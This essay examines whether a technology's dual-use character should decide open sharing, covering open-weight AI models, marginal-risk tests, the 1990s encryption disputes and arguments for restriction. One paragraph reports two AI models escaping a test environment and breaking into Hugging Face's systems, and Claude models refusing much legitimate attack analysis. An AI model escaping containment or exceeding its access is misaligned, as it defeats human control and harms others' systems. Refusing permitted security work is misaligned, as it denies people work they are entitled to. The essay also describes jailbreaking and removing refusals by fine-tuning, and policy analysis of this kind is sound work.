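# Whether the dual-use character of a technology determines whether it should be openly shared

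## What dual use means and what sharing a technology involves

A dual-use technology is one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The usual example is nuclear fission, which runs power stations and powered the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Biology has many other examples. The methods used to make weakened live viruses for vaccines can often help a weapons program too, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004).

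Anyone who discovers or builds a dual-use technology has to decide whether to share it, and with whom. Open sharing means making an idea, method, dataset, program or model available to anyone, without vetting the recipient. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) lists several levels at which the decision comes up: individual scientists, research institutions, professional societies, publishers, national governments and international bodies. In computing, the decision often falls to a software company or an AI developer.

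### Two senses of the term

The older sense of "dual use" comes from export control, the licensing of sales abroad, and contrasts civilian with military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* describes a dual-use item under US rules as one that has civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's list, summarized in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, includes nuclear materials, lasers, marine equipment and telecommunications. The University of Manchester's guidance for its researchers, *Who decides what is classed as dual use*, explains that items are classified by their technical specifications, regardless of what the exporter or buyer intends to do with them.

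The newer sense of dual use, which is the one that matters for open sharing, contrasts benign with harmful use. It took hold in the life sciences after 2001, when Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

The two senses classify technologies differently because the older one depends on who the user is, while the other depends on what the use does. A contributor to *The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) calls the older sense "less moral, and more strategic". A highly lethal poxvirus has an obvious malign use but a doubtful military one, since no army could control where it went, though an apocalyptic cult might not care about that. A drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers, by contrast, has a beneficial military use. An export list that keeps components from rival armies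 may therefore do little about a journal article that would help the cult. The same contributor notes that National Academies reports in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls as a way to handle life-science research.

History explains part of the split. States have held a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, so it was natural to police the line between civilian and military programs. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) point out in *Creative Uses of IT* that biological techniques are far easier to obtain, which turned attention to terrorists and accidents.

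### Why the label cannot rank technologies

Almost everything is dual use if the term means having both benign and malign uses. Rappert and Selgelid's book acknowledges this at the start. The molecular biologist Matthew Meselson argued in 2000, in a passage the National Research Council quotes, that people have turned every major technology, from metallurgy to electronics, to hostile as well as peaceful purposes.

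People use kitchen knives to cut vegetables and occasionally to kill someone. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it, protects bank transfers and hides criminals' plans. According to Riebe and colleagues, encryption was the first information technology that governments regulated as dual-use. After the Second World War, the United States treated it as a largely military good and restricted its export. In the 1990s, as civilian demand grew, it began exempting mass-market products.

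A pathogen sequence is a text file containing the genetic code of a virus or bacterium, which laboratories use to design tests and vaccines. In work published in 2002, American scientists used a polio sequence from the internet to order matching strands of DNA by mail and assemble a live virus that paralyzed and killed mice. The fourth case is an AI model that finds flaws in software, which helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them.

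All four are dual-use, and hardly anyone would want to treat them alike. The differences lie in properties that the label leaves out:

- how many people benefit;
- how many people could misuse the technology, which depends on cost, skill and equipment as well as motive;
- the worst harm that one misuser can do;
- whether the harm spreads by itself, as it does when the thing is self-replicating, meaning able to make working copies of itself that make further copies (a virus and a computer worm both do this);
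- whether defenses exist, and how quickly people can put them in place.

The table gives a rough assessment of the four cases. The pathogen is the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 20 to 100 million people in about a year. American researchers reconstructed it and published the work in 2005.

| | Who benefits | Who could misuse it | Worst harm by one misuser | Does the harm spread by itself? | Defenses |
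|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | A few deaths | No | Police, bystanders, hospitals |
| Encryption | Anyone who goes online | Any criminal with a phone | Indirect: it conceals some other crime | No | Informants and other evidence |
| 1918 flu sequence | Flu researchers, and the public through them | People with virology skills and a laboratory | A pandemic | Yes, once someone has built the virus | Vaccines and drugs, with a delay |
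| AI model that finds software flaws | Makers and users of software | Anyone with access and some skill | Disruption of many computer systems | Only if an attacker builds a worm with it | Repairs, where owners install them |

No single column is enough to rank the rows. Billions of people could misuse the knife, but the harm each could do is limited, while the few people who could misuse the flu sequence could cause extreme harm. Any ranking therefore depends on how heavily one weighs the worst case against the ordinary one, and people reasonably disagree about that.

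Definitions of dual use that succeed in sorting technologies do so by adding a threshold. Lawrence Kerr, a US counterproliferation official, told a panel that all life-science research is dual-use by nature, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. US oversight therefore uses a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. Miami University's *Dual use research* defines this as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The philosopher John Forge's definition, which Riebe and colleagues discuss, requires a "sufficiently high" risk that the item will help to make a weapon. That wording leaves out harms that involve no weapon, such as a laboratory accident. Under both definitions, whether a technology qualifies depends very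 little on its having two uses and mostly on a judgment about how severe or likely the harm is.

### What people share, and how widely

"Sharing a technology" covers several acts. A scientist may share an idea (that a certain change makes a virus more transmissible), a method (the protocol for making the change), data (the resulting sequence) or material (a vial of the virus). A programmer may share code, and an AI developer may share model weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output.

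How much work the recipient still has to do depends on what is shared. An idea shows little more than that something is possible, while working code may need only a computer to run it. Materials are easier to guard than information because someone has to ship them, whereas files are easy to copy. Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term applies to a correct protocol or sequence even if nobody ships any physical material.

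Sharing also comes in degrees. Secrecy is one extreme, and nuclear research has been "born classified" since the 1950s, a phrase Riebe and colleagues cite. A less restrictive option is to publish a finding but withhold the method. US biosecurity advisers recommended this in December 2011 for experiments that had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, then reversed their recommendation three months later.

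Gated access, further along the range, means letting only vetted people use a technology, or letting people use it only through a service that its owner controls. Some restrictions are temporary. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a deadline or a fix. AI developers sometimes practice staged release, widening access step by step so that problems can surface early. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications advisers, describes staged release and a looser arrangement in which anyone may download a model after agreeing to a license that forbids certain uses. Such licenses are hard to enforce. Full release, the other extreme, places no conditions on who receives the technology or what they do with it.

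A developer can share different parts of a single project to different degrees. For example, it might release a base model to everyone but keep the consumer product built on that model closed.

### Downloading a model and using a service

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long calculation. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous number of examples, and a procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the software to run them has the working model.

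Most people use an AI model through a website or programming interface. The model runs on the company's computers and users receive only its output, so the company can filter requests, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. The company gives up those powers when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

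NTIA describes several consequences of releasing a model openly. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, at a small fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. A hospital might do this to handle its records, and because the model runs on the hospital's own machines, no patient data leaves the building. A user can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests, then pass the altered version on. The developer doesn't see any of this and cannot recall the files. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point that anyone could shut down.

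Users can also get around the safeguards on a closed model, either by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse, or by fine-tuning it through the service where the company allows that. A company that notices this can respond, for instance by screening what customers send, but NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. The difference is slightly smaller for very large models, because they tend to run in commercial data centers, and legal demands to take a model down can be directed at those centers.

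### Four terms for weighing a release

*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge allow. A model that gives instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little marginal risk. NTIA compared open-weight models with closed models, other technologies and open-weight models already in circulation. It warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

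The *offense-defense balance* of a disclosure is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. News of a software flaw reaches both groups, and the outcome depends largely on who acts first. A software maker may be able to release a fix within days, but developing a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer.

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. NTIA observed that design information may not be the highest barrier to making a biological or chemical weapon, since producing the agent still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Where skill is the main obstacle, publishing instructions adds less danger than it seems to.

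*Irreversibility* means that nobody can withdraw published information or released weights. A developer who holds a model back can still release it later, though the benefits it would have brought in the meantime are lost. Proof of a danger may appear only after the release that created it, because most research on what models can do uses models that are already out.

### The 2023 "dual-use foundation model"

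In October 2023 US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, since repealed, which defined the term "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. Models counted even if they had built-in safeguards. Developers of such models had to report their plans, among other things, according to SC Media's *Trump repeals 2023 Biden administration executive order on AI*.

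This definition also relied mainly on a list of dangerous abilities, along with a size threshold that soon looked questionable. NTIA noted that many highly capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside the definition, and that better training methods were letting small models match larger ones.

The definition lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Wiley, 2025, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*). His administration's own order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not use the term "dual-use". It directs the head of the National Security Agency to designate "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its provisions to create mandatory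 licensing. Another order and an accord with industry followed on September 29 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later, the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

### The question and three answers

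People disagree about whether a technology's dual-use character determines if its makers should share it openly. One view favors sharing when the benefits are broad and the misuse is narrow, which is arguably true of most dual-use technologies. A second holds that some capabilities scale or spread so far that their makers should restrict them, even when most users would do good with them. A third holds that the dual-use label does not determine the answer and that each release should be judged by its effects. People who hold these views could agree on everything in the table above and still disagree about how much weight to give the worst case, and about whether anyone can judge a release's effects well enough before the release becomes irreversible.

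## The case for openness when benefits are broad and misuse is narrow

Supporters of open sharing rarely defend it for every technology. They defend it for those that many people would use well and few would use badly, and they think most dual-use technologies are of that kind. The argument has five premises:

1. Many people benefit from the technology.
2. Few people would misuse it.
3. Those few could do much the same harm by other means.
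4. When anyone can inspect the technology, more people find its faults and fix them.
5. Restriction concentrates power in whoever keeps access, and it falls mainly on law-abiding people, since criminals ignore it.

The second and third premises rely on a rough estimate of the harm that a release adds, which is the number of misusers, times the harm each one does, times the share of that harm that would not have happened without the release. If there are very few misusers, or if nearly all of the harm would have happened anyway, the added harm will usually be small, and modest benefits can outweigh it. But none of the five premises limits how much harm each misuser does.

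According to the fourth and fifth premises, keeping a technology closed also has disadvantages. Someone who rejects the fourth, and thinks that publishing a system's workings mostly helps attackers, could still favor release because of the other premises.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly weighing a ban on Chinese open models, partly because it feared a crippling cyberattack (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On July 24 a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft organized.

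The signatories address most of the five premises. On benefits, they write that startups, universities and public institutions "can build on advanced models without training one from scratch". On finding faults, they point to open-source software, which runs most of the internet, as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

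They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of released weights and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This argument holds only if defenders gain at least as much from open models as attackers do, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed in a reply three days later. The letter also contains no estimate of how many people would misuse open models or how much damage they could do, so it gives almost no argument for the second premise.

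Nvidia's launch-day copy of the letter lists 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. At the launch, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that these leading sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google have since signed, but Anthropic has not, though Amodei also opposes a ban.

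Many signatories have money at stake. As Forlini points out, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the coding company Replit builds its products on other firms' models and would like them to be cheaper. OpenAI may have worried about a government deciding which models a company can offer. These interests make the 270 signatures weaker evidence than the same number of disinterested opinions, though they don't make the argument wrong.

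*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, an August 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives an example from the previous month. Two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators asked two closed Claude models to help analyze the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and made progress.

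This is a good example of a restriction that hinders law-abiding users. It is a weaker argument for releasing weights to everyone, since a closed model with looser safeguards for vetted security teams would have served Hugging Face just as well. Brookings makes a stronger case with uses that need a model to run locally. A search-and-rescue drone, for example, cannot tolerate the delay of using a distant data center or depend on a connection that may fail.

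### Concentration of power

The worry about concentrated power is about who decides what a widely used technology may do, and it applies whether or not misuse is rare. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the company behind a closed model sets those limits alone, for every user, and they compare this to social media platforms' influence over public discussion. With open weights, other developers can set different limits. Some researchers need to do this. One group simulating how people behave online, including toxic speech, used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output.

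Dependence on a few suppliers also makes failures larger. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks disclosed in 2018 that exploited flaws in Intel and ARM-based processors, exposing a large part of the world's computers at once. A flaw in an AI model that thousands of products share could have a similarly wide effect.

Users can also lose access to a closed model. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. Nobody can do that to a file that thousands of people have already copied. Advocates of restriction count this irreversibility as the main danger of open release, but from the users' point of view it is a protection. Brookings also warns that if a handful of closed providers dominate, they may come to shape the rules that govern them and keep new competitors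 out.

It is less clear how much open weights spread power. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million at early 2024 rates. Most users of open models therefore still depend on a few companies continuing to release them. The signatories of the July letter promise more competition in "cloud chips" as well as among model developers, but Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to openness, thought open models were unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialized hardware less concentrated.

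### The marginal-risk test

Researchers have tried hardest to turn the third premise, that people who would misuse the technology have other means of doing so, into a test. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for judging how much risk an open model adds, and worked through two examples of misuse, automatically searching software for flaws and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

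| Step | Finding software flaws | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open models | Attackers already have free tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
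| 3. Describe the existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms can remove images, but the software has already spread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding this way with open models | Tailored models depict specific people and need little skill; real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily new defenses could meet it | Defenders can use the same models | Hard: the models run on a phone or laptop |
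| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools, and better models don't upset the balance | Models already released will stay in use |
| Result in 2024 | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

Nobody can recall released weights, and this leads to opposite results in the two columns. This is an argument for testing each misuse separately rather than treating "the risk of open models" as one quantity.

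Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They cautioned that an incomplete study may be sound and still fail to show that open models add risk. They also acknowledged that the test does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

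The estimated risk of an open model depends heavily on whether the baseline is a world without the model or the same model offered only through a company's service. The second comparison has to account for how often people get past the service's safeguards. The more often they do, the less risk openness adds. In its July 2024 report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded all of its baselines, including the risk from open-weight models already in circulation.

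If regulators judge each new model only by the risk it adds to those already released, they have no obvious way to catch risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose a government would block any model that adds more than two units of risk, and ten models appear one after another, each adding one unit to the last. All ten pass, and the total risk rises by ten units.

After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. Supporters of openness often cite this report, which left developers free to release open models. But NTIA had only decided to wait, partly because it found that no model of the time gave would-be makers of biological or chemical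 weapons more help than the internet did.

### What has changed since 2024

Evidence on the marginal risk of open models is still thin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk they add compared with closed ones. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one followed all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most followed none.

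The models themselves have changed a great deal. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about level with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The release therefore added little to what existing open-weight models could already do. Yet the best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone build a weapon, but these results are a strong reason to re-examine NTIA's 2024 finding before relying on it now.

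In computer security, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. Two closed models in April 2026 also showed some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had recorded. Kapoor and colleagues had rated the added risk from automated flaw-finding as low on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which now needs retesting.

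*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned that this does not prove them safe. Still, several years of releases without a catastrophe are some evidence against the more alarming predictions about those models, though much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

US policy in the summer of 2026 still leaned toward openness. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt from the administration's planned voluntary review. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump.

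### The dispute over encryption

Advocates of openness can point to encryption, where governments gave similar warnings and the outcome is largely known. For much of the twentieth century, almost no one except governments and their armed forces had strong encryption. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages also had to share a key beforehand, which was impractical for strangers.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this. Each person has two related keys, a public one that anyone can use to scramble a message and a private one that unscrambles it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the idea into a working system called RSA.

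In a toy version of RSA encryption, Alice's public key is the pair 3 and 33, and her private key is 7. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who wants the private key has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. That is trivial here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the number has more than six hundred digits. The method can be public because only the private key has to stay secret.

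The US National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes intercepting foreign communications, had good reason to dislike this. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, recount that intelligence and military officials took steps from the 1970s onward to discourage or halt research on encryption. They feared losing both their domestic monopoly and their ability to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. (Kehl and colleagues worked for a policy institute that favors encryption, and their history takes that side.)

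In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt email and files. Zimmermann argued that reading paper mail had taken the government some labor, whereas an unencrypted email could be read by anyone who intercepted it. US law then classed encryption as a munition, so federal investigators spent about three years examining whether the program's spread abroad was an illegal arms export. They closed the case in 1996 without charges.

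#### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. Manufacturers would put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with a strong, classified method, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. With legal authorization, police could obtain both halves and listen in. Use would be voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of the devices to influence the market.

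Few people outside government liked the chip. Kehl and colleagues report that only two of 320 public comments were favorable, and that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose "the one code endorsed by the U.S. Government" when PGP and other programs were available. The chip is a clear example of the fifth premise, because it would have exposed people who complied while missing the criminals it was meant to catch.

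The plan then failed on technical grounds. Each call carried a data field that let police identify the right key, and the chip verified this field with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try fake fields until one passed, because the checksum had only about 65,000 possible values. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and police could not decrypt it. The flaw was in how the chip checked the field, not in the classified encryption method, which a panel of outside experts had earlier praised.

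#### Export rules and the Bernstein case

A second dispute concerned exports. American companies could sell only weakened encryption abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible keys of that length, few enough for a network of computers to try them all. Some firms shipped the weak version and others stayed out of foreign markets. Customers could buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers, so the rules cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone determined to have it.

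Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program online, and the government said he had to register as an arms dealer and get an export license to do so. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before it could do so. The case added to the pressure for change but never produced a lasting appellate ruling that publishing code is a constitutional right.

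The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In September 1999 it announced an end to nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products, and new rules followed in January 2000.

#### What each side gained

Criminals did benefit from encryption. Organized gangs bought encrypted phones from networks such as EncroChat, which French and Dutch police broke into in 2020. Public-key encryption also makes ransomware far easier, because gangs can lock a victim's files with a public key and sell the victim the private key. Investigators also lost evidence. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats that case as a continuation of the 1990s dispute. Lawmakers tried again in 2020 with a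 bill that could have compelled companies to break their own encryption, according to R Street's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021). The total gain to criminals is hard to estimate, because police may never learn of a crime that encryption conceals.

The gains to everyone else are easier to see. Kehl and colleagues credit strong encryption with enabling online banking and bill payment, electronic medical records, online tax filing and secure remote access to office networks. It also protects people who have reason to fear their own government. However, a keynote published by Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, describes privacy that people have since given up and urges campaigners not to repeat the strategy of the 1990s. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message on its way to a company's server, but it doesn't limit what the company does with the data afterward.

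On balance, the encryption precedent supports openness. Officials were right that criminals would use encryption and that investigators would lose access to some evidence. But they underestimated how much legitimate activity would come to depend on it, and police found other ways into many of the systems criminals used.

### Few misusers, large harms

One objection is that "narrow" may describe only how many people misuse a technology, not how much harm they do. For example, if 100,000 fraudsters each steal $1,000, the total loss is $100 million. If ten people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, which makes this group far more dangerous even though it is ten thousand times smaller.

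Defenders of openness have two replies. They can add a sixth premise, that no single misuser can do enormous damage. The argument then still holds for encryption and most ordinary software, but it no longer covers all dual-use technologies. Or they can rely on the third premise and say that the ten people could start the pandemic anyway. The argument then depends entirely on estimates of marginal risk, which are still poor after two years of further work. The first reply seems better because it makes clear which technologies the argument covers.

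Misuse can also be broad while each act does limited damage. A great many people can make fake sexual images, for example, and each act hurts one person badly. Kapoor and colleagues favored acting against the models built for this purpose and the sites that distribute the images. They did not conclude that developers should withhold image models, since existing ones already ran on phones. Even when misuse is broad, then, restricting the underlying technology may not be the best response.

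### Whether encryption is a fair example

The other objection is that encryption is mainly defensive. My encrypted bank transfer is just as safe if a drug dealer also encrypts messages. But if an attacker and I both have an AI model that finds software flaws, I am safe only if I find and repair the flaws in my software before the attacker uses them. Ransomware does use encryption as a weapon, but the attacker still has to get into the victim's computer by some other means.

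The objection is largely correct. It weakens the precedent as evidence about the second premise, because we can learn little from the success of encryption about how much harm a more offensive technology would do.

The precedent is better evidence for the third and fifth premises. Export limits failed because the mathematics was public and foreign products were on sale, and that reasoning holds whether or not a technology is defensive. It applies to an AI model as long as people can download something comparable elsewhere, as they could after Moonshot released Kimi K3. But if only one laboratory has a capability, it could still keep that capability from most people, at least until someone else develops it.

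## The case for restriction when harm can scale and spread

Supporters of restriction can accept that most people would use a technology well. Their argument is about technologies that would let a single misuser do enormous damage, and it runs as follows:

1. One person or small group can cause mass harm with the technology.
2. Open sharing multiplies the number of people who could do so.
3. Defenses take longer to build than attacks.
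4. Nobody can undo the release.
5. Therefore even a very small share of bad actors is enough to outweigh broad benefits.

Slow defenses and irreversibility matter because they remove the usual ways of recovering from a mistake. If defenders could respond within days, or an owner could recall what it had released, a bad decision would be a temporary problem. The argument applies only to technologies that meet the first premise. Kitchen knives and encryption don't, so someone can accept the argument and still favor sharing most dual-use technologies.

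### How risk grows with access

Suppose that everyone with access to a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If N people have access and act independently, the chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.999999^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^N.

| People with access | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
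|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

The ten-year column is relevant because a release is permanent. The risk keeps accumulating until someone builds an adequate defense.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill ten million people. If 1,000 people have the technology, the expected toll is about 10,000 deaths a year, so giving it to them does more good than harm only if it saves more lives than that. If a million people have it, the expected toll is about ten million deaths a year, and very few technologies save that many lives. The calculation is also a problem for anyone who wants to limit access to a thousand vetted experts, since 10,000 expected deaths a year is already a great many.

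### What the result depends on

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. If the true figure were one in a billion, a million people would create a yearly risk of 0.1%. It is hard to tell from experience which figure is right. Suppose 10,000 people had been able to cause a pandemic for 20 years and none had done it. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would rule out only yearly rates above about one in 67,000 per person, so both one in a million and one in a billion would remain possible.

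The table also assumes that people act independently, but one attack may inspire others, or a single group may recruit several people with access. Such links cluster catastrophes together, which lowers the chance of at least one but leaves the expected number unchanged. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from a million people drops from 63% to 43%.

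The assumption of equal skill matters much more. If only one in a thousand of the million people could carry out the attack, there are 1,000 potential attackers and the yearly risk falls back to 0.1%. This is why the need for tacit knowledge is such an important protection in biology. A technology that supplied the missing skill, as some people fear AI models will, would remove much of that protection.

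The assumption that all users are equally likely to intend harm is just as doubtful. The first thousand users of a new laboratory method are probably professionals with careers to lose, while the wider public includes people with less to lose. Someone planning an attack will also look for the means. The number of downloads is therefore a poor guide to the danger of open sharing. It would be better to count the people anywhere who have both the motive and the skill to cause harm.

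Lastly, the formula should count only the risk that a release adds, so the table overstates the danger when people can already get an equivalent tool elsewhere.

### Mass destruction from knowledge alone

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a well-known early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. By contrast, he expected that small groups would be able to misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics without large facilities or rare materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would then amplify the harm, because one organism or machine could become many, while a bomb explodes only once.

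Joy did not expect defenses to help. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed something like an immune system to protect the living world from runaway microscopic machines, but Joy thought it might attack the living world itself. Joy instead proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This goes well beyond restricting release, because it would stop the research.

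Joy's model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons program. By his account, the weapons took enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily. He admitted that relinquishment would be hard to verify in industries that are mostly commercial, because inspectors would need unprecedented access and companies would have to reveal much of what they now keep secret.

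In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which true information can be dangerous. He calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard, because the details themselves are useful to an attacker. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, once people knew that fission could make a bomb, a capable team could work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public, because the warning can direct attackers to the best of their many options.

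Attention hazards are a problem for the marginal-risk test, which treats public information as already available. For example, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) how researchers published a method for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and journalists then explained the implications to a much larger audience.

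#### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are technologies with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom credits luck, not care, for the fact that nobody has drawn a black one.

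Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it, and they would have struggled to confiscate all the metal. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If the share were exactly one in a million, a random group of a million people would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person.

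Another of Bostrom's examples separates the effect of scale from the effect of spread. If a team of five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

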